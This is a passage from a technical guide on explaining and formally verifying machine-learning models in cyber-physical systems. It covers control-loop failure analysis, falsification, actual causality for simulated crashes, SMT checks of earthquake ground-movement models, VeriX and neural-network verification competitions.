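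Engineers should report results separately for the condition the correction was meant to fix. If the pump monitor performed poorly during cold starts, they need to test the corrected monitor on enough new cold-start faults to judge the correction. If it catches all 300 of 300 independent faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such faults under the same conditions.

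They should also run the old and new models on the same cases and count both the corrected errors and the new ones. The gaze network's gain of 0.28 points equals about 370 of its 132,630 test images. Retraining could have corrected 370 errors and introduced none, or corrected 1,000 and introduced 630. Both alternatives to HUDD made this network slightly less accurate overall, so retraining on additional images can do harm.

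After correcting the model, engineers should recompute the explanations with the same inputs, replacement data and settings as before. Otherwise, a change in the explanation may come from the method instead of the model. They should write down beforehand which change they expect. For example, if a bearing monitor relied on electrical interference from a test bench, and the team retrained it with interference in both healthy and faulty recordings, the frequency band of the interference should now receive a much smaller score. The engineers can confirm this by adding interference to healthy recordings and checking that it no longer causes alarms. They should also check which inputs gained influence, because the monitor may now rely on another peculiarity of the bench, such as a slightly different motor speed.

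Finally, engineers need to search for new errors, including under conditions that the old model handled well. They can repeat the sweeps and other tests of their written expectations, and retest for every weakness they corrected earlier. Formal verification can sometimes find failures on inputs that no data set contains.

For vision networks, engineers can also cluster the old and new models' failures together. A cluster made up mostly of the new model's failures suggests that the correction introduced a weakness. Features from a separate photo network suit this comparison because they stay the same when the tested network changes. HUDD's heatmaps depend on the tested network, whose neurons may play different roles after retraining. If engineers also correct the new weakness, they need another unused set of test data.

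## Explaining failures of the whole control loop

In a control loop, a model's outputs change its later inputs. An explanation of a single output doesn't show how earlier outputs affected the input. To find out why a vehicle crashed or a tank overflowed, engineers have to explain a whole run, meaning everything the system and its surroundings did from start to finish.

### How a small error leads to a collision

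Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 42 metres from a parked lorry. A learned model estimates the distance from camera images. A controller repeatedly calculates the deceleration that would stop the car 2 metres short of the lorry:

deceleration = speed² / (2 × (estimated distance − 2)).

With correct estimates, the car brakes at 5.0 m/s² and stops in the right place after four seconds. The table shows what happens if the model always overestimates the distance by 3 metres.

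| Time | Estimated distance | True distance | Speed | Deceleration | True distance with correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.0 m | 42.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 4.65 m/s² | 42.0 m |
| 1 s | 27.3 m | 24.3 m | 15.3 m/s | 4.65 m/s² | 24.5 m |
| 2 s | 14.3 m | 11.3 m | 10.7 m/s | 4.65 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| 3 s | 5.9 m | 2.9 m | 6.0 m/s | 4.65 m/s² | 4.5 m |
| 3.6 s | 3.0 m | 0 m (collision) | 3.0 m/s | 4.65 m/s² | 2.3 m |

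The first estimate is only 7% too high, and after one second the car is less than 20 centimetres from where it should be. Attributions would probably look normal too, because the distance model may well have based its estimate on the lorry, and the braking command depends on distance and speed, as it should. An error of 1 metre would have been harmless, because the car would still have stopped 1 metre short. Engineers therefore can't tell how much error is acceptable by studying the distance model alone.

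Feedback corrects many other errors. If the brakes deliver 10% less than the controller commands, the car slows too little, so the controller next commands harder braking and the car still stops roughly where it should. The controller can't correct the distance error this way because it calculates each command from the wrong distance. Compensation can also hide a fault, so the weak brakes may go unnoticed until the car needs more braking than they can deliver.

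### Requirements over time and their margins

To search for failures automatically, engineers need a requirement that a program can check on a whole run. They often write it in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons such as "distance ≥ 1" with operators such as "always" and "eventually" and a time interval. For the car, a requirement could be

always[0, 5] (distance ≥ 1),

which means that the car stays at least 1 metre from the lorry for the first five seconds.

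The program also calculates a margin, which papers call robustness. A positive margin means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative one that it breaks it. The rules are simple:

- For a comparison, the margin is the distance from the limit, here distance − 1.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval.
- For "eventually", it is the largest margin in the interval.

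With correct estimates, the car's distances at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds are 42, 24.5, 12, 4.5, 2 and 2 metres. Subtracting 1 from each gives 41, 23.5, 11, 3.5, 1 and 1, and the margin is the smallest of these, +1. If the model overestimates by 0.5 metres, the margin falls to +0.5, and if it overestimates by 1.5 metres, the margin falls to −0.5. A search program can use this decline to move towards a failure, whereas a pass-or-fail result would give it no direction until it found one.

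The program has to sample the run often enough. In the run with the 3-metre error, the last whole-second reading before the collision is 2.9 metres, which would give a margin of +1.9 despite the collision.

### Searching for runs that fail

Falsification is the search for a run with a negative margin. A program describes the inputs with a few numbers, simulates the run, calculates the margin and uses it to choose the next inputs. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values describe each run. Full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards gave a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout gave 120.2, a margin of about −0.2, so that run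 is a counterexample.

They compared several search methods on standard benchmarks, running each search ten times. FReaK, the strongest existing tool on most of the benchmarks, learns a surrogate model of the system and calculates which inputs should give the lowest margin. Their own tool uses a language model to suggest inputs. The table gives the average number of simulations per successful search.

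| Requirement | Random inputs | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | No failure found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| If engine speed stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed is at most 35 for the first 4 | 74.4 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| A rule about gear changes | 923 (one search in ten) | 8.7 | No failure found |
| A neural-network controller | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97 (one search in ten) |
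| A steam condenser with a neural-network controller | No failure found | 45.1 | No failure found |

The language model did well where the signal names suggested what to try, such as full throttle and no braking. It did badly on some gear rules, where the margin is the same for many different inputs and so can't guide the search. It was also limited to 100 simulations per search, compared with 1,500 for the other methods. The benchmarks have been public for years, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

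A falsifier can return any failure, however unlikely. Corso and colleagues describe two related tasks that take probability into account: finding the most likely failure, which requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs, and estimating the overall probability of failure. They also warn that signals with large values can dominate the margin, so engineers may have to put signals such as speed and engine revolutions on a common scale.

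### Finding the component and the input responsible

Once engineers have a failing run, they can look for the first component that went wrong by comparing each component's output with the correct output for the input it actually received. In the braking example, the distance model is wrong from the start, while the controller responds correctly to every estimate. If engineers instead compared the braking commands with those from a successful run, they would wrongly blame the controller as well.

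They can confirm the result by feeding the true distance from the simulator to the controller and rerunning the simulation. The car then stops in time, so the collision depended on the distance error. This test requires access to the signals between components. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) adds that methods for locating faulty components reveal little about which inputs triggered the failure, or when.

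The tool DeCaF looks for a counterfactual, which is a small change to the inputs that turns a failing run into a passing one. It trains a surrogate model to predict whether a run will pass, uses it to find promising changes, and then checks each change in the simulator. In tests on 402 failing runs from three simulated vehicle systems, the best version found a working change for 82% of the failures, averaged over the systems. Another version proposed a change for every failure, but about 30% of these changes did not work in the simulator. Engineers should therefore not trust a counterfactual that only a surrogate has confirmed.

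A change that works can also include unnecessary parts. In one example, the engine exceeded 4,750 rpm within the first 10 seconds. DeCaF changed the throttle during the first 7 seconds, the brake from about 17 seconds, and the throttle again from about 36 seconds. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, the two later changes cannot have helped.

Ghazal and colleagues test for this by undoing the changes to one input signal at a time and rerunning. That would show that the brake change was unnecessary, but it would miss the late throttle change because the test undoes both throttle changes together. Engineers should also undo each change separately.

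### What counts as a cause

Changing one factor and rerunning is a good way to test whether that factor caused a failure, but the test can fail when there is a backup. Suppose a faulty controller opens a drain valve and empties a tank, and a backup controller with the same fault would have opened the valve a second later. The tank would have emptied even without the first command, so the test would wrongly rule out the first controller as the cause.

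The theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, deals with such cases. It concerns the causes of one particular event, not general tendencies. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) uses the definition from Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. A set of factors X with the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
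2. There are other values for X with which the outcome would not have occurred, possibly while some other factors are held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition solves the problem of the backup. The backup did not send a command in the actual run, so engineers can keep it from sending one when they remove the first command. The tank then stays full, so the first command is a cause. If both controllers had sent the command at the same moment, the two commands together would be the cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant factors.

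Engineers can apply the definition to the collision with the lorry by changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Result | Is the original value a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error of 0 instead of 3 metres | Stops 2 metres short | Yes |
| Planned gap of 4 instead of 2 metres | Stops 1 metre short | Yes |
| Starting speed of 10 instead of 20 m/s | Collides at 1.5 m/s | No, if only speeds from 5 to 20 m/s are possible |

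Two causes meet the definition here, but it doesn't determine which one to correct. Whether speed counts as a cause also depends on which speeds the engineers consider possible, since a car that never moves can't collide.

### Applying actual causality to crashes

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain crashes of a simulated car on a track with obstacles. Researchers had previously applied it to image classifiers, for example to find a minimal set of pixels that produces the same classification when all the others are black. Elimelech and colleagues look for a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash when all the others are removed. They call this set a sufficient explanation.

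They made three adjustments for physical systems. First, a crash into a different obstacle counts as a different failure. Without this rule, a set of obstacles that makes the car crash somewhere else could pass as an explanation of the original crash. Second, an obstacle the car never observed can't be part of the explanation. Third, the shape of the track stays fixed, because engineers can't remove it the way they can remove an obstacle.

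The simplest algorithm tries every subset of the observed obstacles, which takes 1,024 simulations for ten obstacles. A faster one works in four steps.

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, rerun the simulation each time and record which removals prevent the original crash.
2. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest group found that contains it and prevents the crash, with no smaller part of the group doing so. An obstacle that is in no such group gets 0.
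3. Starting with the obstacle that has the highest responsibility, add obstacles to an empty track until the original crash occurs again.
4. Try all subsets of the added obstacles and keep the smallest one that reproduces the crash.

An obstacle has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and 1/3 if two other obstacles must be removed with it.

Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes in the LiteRacer simulator, where a neural network steers the car using laser scans. Each row of the table gives medians over eight crashes. The last two columns differ in the number of random removals in step 1.

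| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Simulations, all subsets | Simulations, faster algorithm, 100 removals | Simulations, faster algorithm, 200 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

The faster algorithm found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case, although it is not guaranteed to. It saved a lot of work on the tracks with 12 or 15 obstacles, provided it made enough random removals, but on the smallest tracks it was slower than trying every subset. Step 4 is worth the extra simulations. Without it, the algorithm needed only 207 simulations for 15 obstacles, but the median explanation contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

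The paper measures computational effort by the number of simulations and gives no running times. If one simulation took ten seconds, 399 would take a little over an hour and 1,152 would take more than three hours.

In a follow-up by largely the same team, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles as well as removing them. They define

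responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest change that prevents the crash).

In one case, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new definition, their values ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. The three obstacles with the highest values were the only ones needed to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.

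The other two obstacles show why engineers need both kinds of test. Removing either one prevented the crash, probably because the car then took a different path, but the crash could also occur with both absent. An engineer who saw only the sufficient explanation would not know that these two obstacles mattered in the original scene.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking in LiteRacer and a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, with 15 types of track and 10 to 14 obstacles. The new ranking placed the obstacles from the explanations higher than the old ranking did in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and obstacle count, and the two tied in the other.

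### Learned controllers

Both studies explain which surroundings led to the crash, but not why the neural network steered as it did. An attribution for one steering command can suggest which parts of the laser scan the network used, and a decision tree extracted from the controller can approximate the rule behind the command. Neither shows how earlier commands brought the car to that position, or whether a different command would have prevented the crash. Jha found that common explanation methods usually leave out physical context, such as weather or vibration.

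Attributions for the last commands before a crash can be particularly misleading. Suppose the brakes in the lorry example can deliver a deceleration of at most 8 m/s². Full braking from 3.2 seconds would have prevented the collision, but full braking from 3.3 seconds would have been too late. An attribution for the command at 3.5 seconds would explain a decision that could no longer prevent the crash.

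Counterfactual runs can find the decisions that affected whether the failure occurred. Engineers save the state of the simulator at regular intervals during the failing run. From each saved state, they replace the controller's action for a short time, hand control back and record whether the failure still occurs. With 40 saved states and five alternative actions for each, this takes 200 partial simulations. The results show when the controller could still have avoided the failure and which actions would have worked.

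The engineers can then compute attributions for the commands in that period and test them the same way. If an attribution suggests that the network turned left because of a reflection in the laser scan, they can delete the reflection from the scans and rerun from that point. If the car no longer crashes, the reflection contributed to the crash. If the car still turns left, the attribution was probably wrong. If it turns right and crashes anyway, the attribution may be correct, but the reflection alone does not explain the crash.

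### When the simulator is wrong or finds no failure

All these methods rely on the simulator to show what would have happened. If it models only dry roads, the car with correct distance estimates stops in time in every run. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit the lorry at 8 m/s. A simulator can also produce failures that would not occur in reality. Engineers should therefore replay recorded journeys in the simulator, compare the results with the recordings, and, when it is safe, reproduce important failures on a test track.

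Random variation between runs also makes failures harder to explain. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the surroundings vary, so the same scene always gives the same result. If sensor noise or other traffic varies from run to run, a crash may disappear by chance rather than because of the change being tested. Engineers then have to repeat the original and changed runs many times and compare how often each fails.

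A search that finds no failure may have missed one. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random inputs found no failure for six of the 21 requirements in ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK found a failure for all six in every search. The language model was best or tied for best on 14 requirements, but it found no failure for four others, where FReaK found one in every search.

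As with the trials of known faults, a series of random runs without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that engineers draw the runs independently from realistic conditions and the simulator is accurate. A falsifier's runs give no such limit, because it doesn't sample conditions at the rate they occur in service. Even if the failure rate is very low, a run that nobody has simulated could still be dangerous, and only a proof over all inputs could rule that out.

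## Proving what an explanation can only suggest

A formal proof covers every input in a stated domain, including inputs that nobody has recorded or simulated. It requires engineers to write the model's computation as a formula and to state the rule being checked just as precisely. Kumar did both for models that predict ground movement in earthquakes, and also used SHAP to explain their predictions.

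These models predict a hazard but control nothing, so their outputs never affect their later inputs. The method still carries over to cyber-physical systems because the proof depends only on the model's thresholds and weights, not on whether an input is a groundwater depth or a motor temperature. The rules are also the same kinds as the pump monitor's: a threshold, the direction of an effect, and conditions on several inputs. For a learned controller, such a proof covers each command separately. A proof about the whole control loop also needs equations for how the plant responds.

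### Four rules for ground movement

When an earthquake shakes wet, loose soil, the soil can behave like a liquid and slide sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank. Kumar used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground had moved more than 0.3 metres at 42% of them. The models have four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope of the ground and the peak acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking in units of gravity (g). A positive score means the model's estimated probability of movement is above 50%.

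| Rule | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | No movement predicted if groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Surface effects become negligible when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score, with all else unchanged | Soil dynamics |
| C | No movement predicted if the free face is over 2.5 km away and shaking is below 0.35 g | Further than any documented movement in Christchurch, and weaker than the 0.37 g at which movement is confirmed |
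| D | Same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1% | Even less reason for the ground to move |

Any model that meets rule C also meets rule D, so checking rule D only helps to show whether a violation of C persists on flat ground.

Rule B follows from physics, but engineers chose the thresholds in the other three rules for this region. A proof of rule A would therefore show that a model respects the 5-metre threshold, but not that 5 metres is the right one. The choice hardly mattered here, because the unconstrained model violated rule A at all seven thresholds Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres.

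### From trees to a formula

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then-else statements, and a tree ensemble adds up their results. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees:

h₁ = if depth < 2.5, then (if shaking < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if shaking < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05)

h₂ = if distance < 1.0, then 0.2, else −0.3.

The model's score is h₁ + h₂, which can take eight values.

| | Distance under 1 km | Distance 1 km or more |
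|---|---|---|
| Depth under 2.5 m, shaking under 0.42 g | 0.50 | 0 |
| Depth under 2.5 m, shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Depth 2.5 m or more, shaking under 0.42 g | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Depth 2.5 m or more, shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

To check rule A, engineers use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. They give it the opposite of the rule:

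depth > 5 and h₁ + h₂ > 0.

Only the last two rows of the table apply to depths above 5 metres, and both contain a positive score. The solver might return a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g, which give a score of 0.25. This counterexample shows that the model violates the rule. If h₂ were −0.1 instead of 0.2 at short distances, the two positive scores would become −0.20 and −0.05. The solver would then report that no values satisfy the formula, which would prove that the model follows the rule.

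The real ensemble has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. These trees also divide the input ranges into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score, so the solver always reaches an answer eventually. A single condition can rule out many regions at once, so the solver does not have to check them one by one.

The formula has to match the deployed model exactly. If engineers forget the constant that the ensemble adds to every score, all the scores are wrong. XGBoost, which built these trees, rounds numbers to 32 bits, whereas the solver calculates exactly. Kumar therefore rounded the formula's thresholds to 32 bits too. He then ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm its score.

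The solver can find violations that ordinary testing misses. Kumar tested rule C on a grid with 200 values for each input, or 1.6 billion combinations. This took 184 seconds and found no violation, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occur only on almost flat ground in a 5-metre range of distances, from 2.500 to 2.505 km, and the grid points were about 16.5 metres apart.

Rule B is harder to check because it compares two inputs that differ only in the shaking. The direct method is to put two copies of the model into one formula. Checking that formula took 480 seconds for an ensemble that meets the rule. Checking each tree separately is faster. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum of their outputs cannot fall either. All 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. This shortcut can prove that a model meets the rule but not that it breaks it, because if one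 tree's output falls, others may compensate. In that case, engineers have to go back to the direct method.

### Verify, fix and verify again

In the cycle Kumar proposes for improving a model, engineers train it for accuracy, check it against the rules, use the counterexamples to choose a correction, and check all the rules again. The table shows the results for XGBoost and explainable boosting machines, the additive models described earlier. A constraint here forces the score to change in only one direction as an input rises.

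| Model | Test accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| XGBoost, constraints on depth, distance and shaking | 69.3% | Violated | Proven | Violated | Violated |
| Additive, unconstrained | 80.1% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Additive, constraint on shaking | 70.5% | Violated | Proven | Violated | Violated |
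| Additive, constraints on all four inputs | 67.2% | Violated | Proven | Proven | Proven |

The constraints guarantee rule B but not rule A, because they fix the direction of an effect and not its size. In the constrained XGBoost model, deeper groundwater can only lower the score. At a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres and a free face 11 metres away, it does not lower the score enough to stop the model from predicting movement. The fully constrained additive model fails rule A by a much smaller margin. Its counterexample has a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres and a predicted probability of 50.3%.

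The loss of accuracy is large. A model that always predicted no movement would be right at about 58% of the sites. The fully constrained model beats that by only about 9 percentage points, while unconstrained XGBoost beats it by about 24. Kumar also trained 33 variants with different settings, and none combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance. For this comparison he checked only rule B, on 120 sampled series of shaking values. That is enough to rule out the accurate variants, since a single violation rules out full compliance, but not to prove that the other variants comply.

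Most of the loss seems to come from rule B, since the additive model lost 9.6 points when only the shaking was constrained. Rules A, C and D only forbid predicting movement under certain conditions, so engineers could enforce them with a fixed limit on the output. Kumar mentions this correction but does not test it. A model that meets rule B would still meet it with these limits added, because they never raise a score and lower it only where the shaking is weak or, at every level of shaking, where the groundwater is deep. For rule C, the limit would affect only four sites in the training data, none of which moved. But a fixed limit does not correct the underlying weakness, because the model could still predict movement with high confidence at 4.99 metres and switch abruptly to predicting none at 5 metres.

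It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy would have carried over to other earthquakes. All the sites come from one earthquake, in which the strength of the shaking depended on location, so an unconstrained model may have used the shaking partly to recognise districts where the ground moved. Only data from other earthquakes could settle this.

A readable model is not necessarily easier to verify. The solver checked each single-ensemble rule for XGBoost in under a second, but one check of the unconstrained additive model took 1,331 seconds. That model's tables for pairs of inputs turn into about 23,400 if-then-else conditions.

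### What SHAP showed about a violation

In one counterexample to rule A, the groundwater is at a depth of 5.65 metres. Unconstrained XGBoost gives this case a 91% probability of movement, with a score of 2.31. Kumar computed the SHAP values for this prediction.

| Input | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
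| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

An engineer who saw only this explanation might well accept the prediction, because the free face is fairly close, the shaking is strong and the ground slopes. The groundwater depth, which makes the prediction a violation, ranks last.

Kumar rightly concludes that explanations cannot replace formal verification, but SHAP did not make a mistake here. It showed how the model reached its score, and rule A was not part of its input. Once the solver had found this case, an engineer who knew the rule could see the violation without SHAP, because the depth was over 5 metres and the model predicted movement.

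SHAP then helps with the repair. The other three inputs raise the score by 2.80 from an average of about −0.37, while the depth lowers it by only 0.12. If the other contributions stayed the same, the depth would have to lower the score by at least 2.43 to satisfy the rule. The model therefore gives far too little weight to deep groundwater, at least at this site.

For rule B, SHAP did reveal the problem. A dependence plot shows an input's SHAP values at many sites against the input itself. The average SHAP value for shaking dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, where it should have risen. The solver confirmed the violation with a case in which raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. Even a steadily rising plot would not have proved the rule, because it averages over a sample of sites.

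A counterexample proves that the model violates the rule for at least one input, not for all inputs the rule covers. Kumar overstates this at one point by writing that any input with groundwater deeper than 5 metres violates rule A. In the two-tree example, the violations occur only within 1 km of a free face, and the predictions further away are correct.

A single counterexample also doesn't show how serious the problem is. For rule A, one search returned a score of 0.065 and another returned 1.405, although the model can reach at least 2.31. To find the worst case, engineers can ask the solver for an input that scores above 1, then above 2, and so on until it proves that none exists. To learn how common violations are, they need to sample realistic inputs.

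As with sweeps, some counterexamples may be physically impossible. Engineers can add known relationships to the formula, for example that two thermometers on the same bearing differ by at most 5 °C. The proof then no longer covers a broken thermometer, so they should check the rule with and without this condition.

### Explanations that guarantee the output

A solver can also produce explanations. An abductive explanation is one of the minimal sufficient sets described earlier. Fixing the inputs in the set guarantees the output, and leaving any of them out loses the guarantee. Another sufficient set may have fewer inputs.

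The two-tree model is simple enough for a reader to find such an explanation by hand. The model predicts movement for the counterexample with a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g. The reader starts with all three inputs fixed and releases them one at a time.

1. Release the depth. With the distance and shaking fixed, the score is 0.70 or 0.25. Both are positive, so the depth is unnecessary.
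2. Release the shaking as well. With only the distance fixed, the lowest score is 0.10, so the shaking is also unnecessary.
3. Release the distance too. The score can now fall to −0.40, so the distance has to stay.

The explanation contains only the distance, so the model predicts movement at 0.5 km from a free face however deep the groundwater is. This shows that the model violates rule A, which a SHAP value could not establish.

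The order in which engineers release the inputs can change the explanation. Suppose the depth is 1.5 metres instead, so that the score is 0.70. If they release the depth first, the explanation is again the distance alone. Releasing the distance first leaves scores of 0.70 and 0.20, so the distance is unnecessary. They can then release neither the depth nor the shaking without losing the guarantee, so the explanation is depth and shaking together. Both explanations are correct, so an input missing from one may still matter.

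For a real ensemble, the solver checks each step. Kumar describes this procedure but reports no such explanations for the earthquake models.

### VeriX

Letting the inputs outside the explanation take any value is often too demanding for neural networks. An image classifier may keep the same answer only if few pixels are released in this way. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) therefore lets each released input change by at most ε. The inputs in the explanation stay fixed, and the output may change by at most δ, which is 0 for a classifier because the label must not change.

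VeriX goes through the inputs once, starting with those that affect the output least when changed alone. For each one, a network verifier checks whether the output stays within δ of its original value when this input and all those already excluded vary by up to ε. If it does, VeriX excludes the input from the explanation. Otherwise VeriX includes it, and the verifier's counterexample gives the user a counterfactual showing how the output could change.

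The table compares VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, which looks for image regions that are almost sufficient for the label. Each digit image has 784 pixels, and each traffic sign image has 1,024. VeriX allowed changes of 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

| Method | Digits: pixels in explanation | Digits: time | Signs: pixels in explanation | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
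| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX gave the smallest explanations but took much longer. Wu and colleagues also tested the Anchors explanations by overlaying each one on 1,000 other images. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations preserved the label in all 1,000. Their comparison of this result with VeriX's guarantee is not quite fair, because replacing a background is a much larger change than the 5% or 0.5% per pixel that the guarantee covers.

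The size of an explanation depends heavily on ε. With ε set to 1%, VeriX released every pixel in one image of a zero, leaving an empty explanation. This proves that changes this small cannot alter the label, but it does not show what the network relies on.

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. The explanations included the painted lines and, less obviously, an unpainted area in the lower middle of the image, probably because the network also uses the absence of a line there. They set ε to 5% and suggest that modest changes in brightness from weather will not compromise taxiing. The guarantee doesn't support this, because it holds only if the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and a change in brightness affects those pixels too.

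Computation time limits the method. The digit network in the table had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. For a larger network that recognises traffic signs, one explanation took about 3.6 hours. A faster verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" handled a network with 106,416 ReLU units in about 2.4 hours. Each "unknown" adds an input to the explanation, which preserves the guarantee but makes the explanation larger. On the digits, the size rose from 181 to 331 pixels. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports smaller explanations and shorter times with a successor, VeriX+.

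### How network verifiers work and what they can handle

Verifiers usually calculate limits on what each unit in a neural network can output, because the network does not divide its inputs into boxes with constant outputs. Suppose x is a pressure's deviation from normal, and a network scores the size of that deviation. One ReLU unit outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. If x lies between −1 and 1 bar, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the score is at most 2.

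This does not prove a rule that the score never exceeds 1.5, but the verifier can then split the range of x in two. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit outputs 0. The score is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the rule.

The best tools use more precise limits that track how the units depend on one another, so they need fewer splits. But each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they do not prove false claims but may fail to reach an answer.

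An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks, using standard file formats and equal-cost hardware (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In both 2025 and 2026, the best tools combined limits of this kind with splitting and ran on graphics processors. The table shows selected results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Some of the time limits are averages.

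| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems, safety in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 1.5 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | About 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
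| Classification of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the rule or finds a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

The difficulty of a proof depends at least as much on how many inputs may vary, and by how much, as on the number of parameters. The networks for generated images have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The component-life networks are more like a plant monitor, since they read several sensors over time, but in their robustness problems only 2 to 16 readings vary, by 5% to 40%, and the others keep their recorded values. Proving a rule for every combination of 3,060 readings in a water plant could be far harder.

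Proofs for the control problems come closest to showing that a whole control loop is safe. Each problem combines a network with equations of motion, and the verifier has to show, among other things, that once the system is in a set of safe states, it never leaves that set. These results depend on the equations being right, and the systems have at most six state variables.

The photograph problems, which α,β-CROWN's developers proposed, exclude images that a simple method could verify, so the tools would probably solve more than 80% of an unfiltered set. But even networks trained to be easy to verify can't be verified on every image they classify correctly. One such network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the classification would stay correct if every pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. It had up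 to 1,000 seconds per image.

Strict proofs of this kind are still not feasible for much larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify next-word predictions by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for very small input changes. It multiplies an estimated limit by a safety factor. A factor of 2 gave no false guarantees in 450 test cases, but the result is not a proof because the factor was chosen by testing.

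Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for an early prototype with a software bug. The correct answer is generally unknown, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Engineers should therefore run at least two independently written verifiers on each rule. Future competitions may require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important how the tools were written. The 2026 runner-up, written in two months with an AI coding assistant, has no errors on the list.

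Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and different hardware can round differently. If a controller must never command more than 10 bar, engineers can try to prove a limit of 9.99 bar, which is sufficient if rounding errors stay below 0.01 bar.

### Why perception is hard to specify

A verifier needs a formula for the inputs that a rule covers. For sensor readings, this can be as simple as "outlet pressure below 2 bar", but nobody can write a comparable formula for all images that contain a pedestrian. The competition's problems use three substitutes.

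The most common set of inputs to verify contains a single photograph and every version of it in which the pixels change slightly. This set is easy to define, but a proof over it covers only images very similar to the photograph. It does not cover an image in which a pedestrian stands a metre further left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount.

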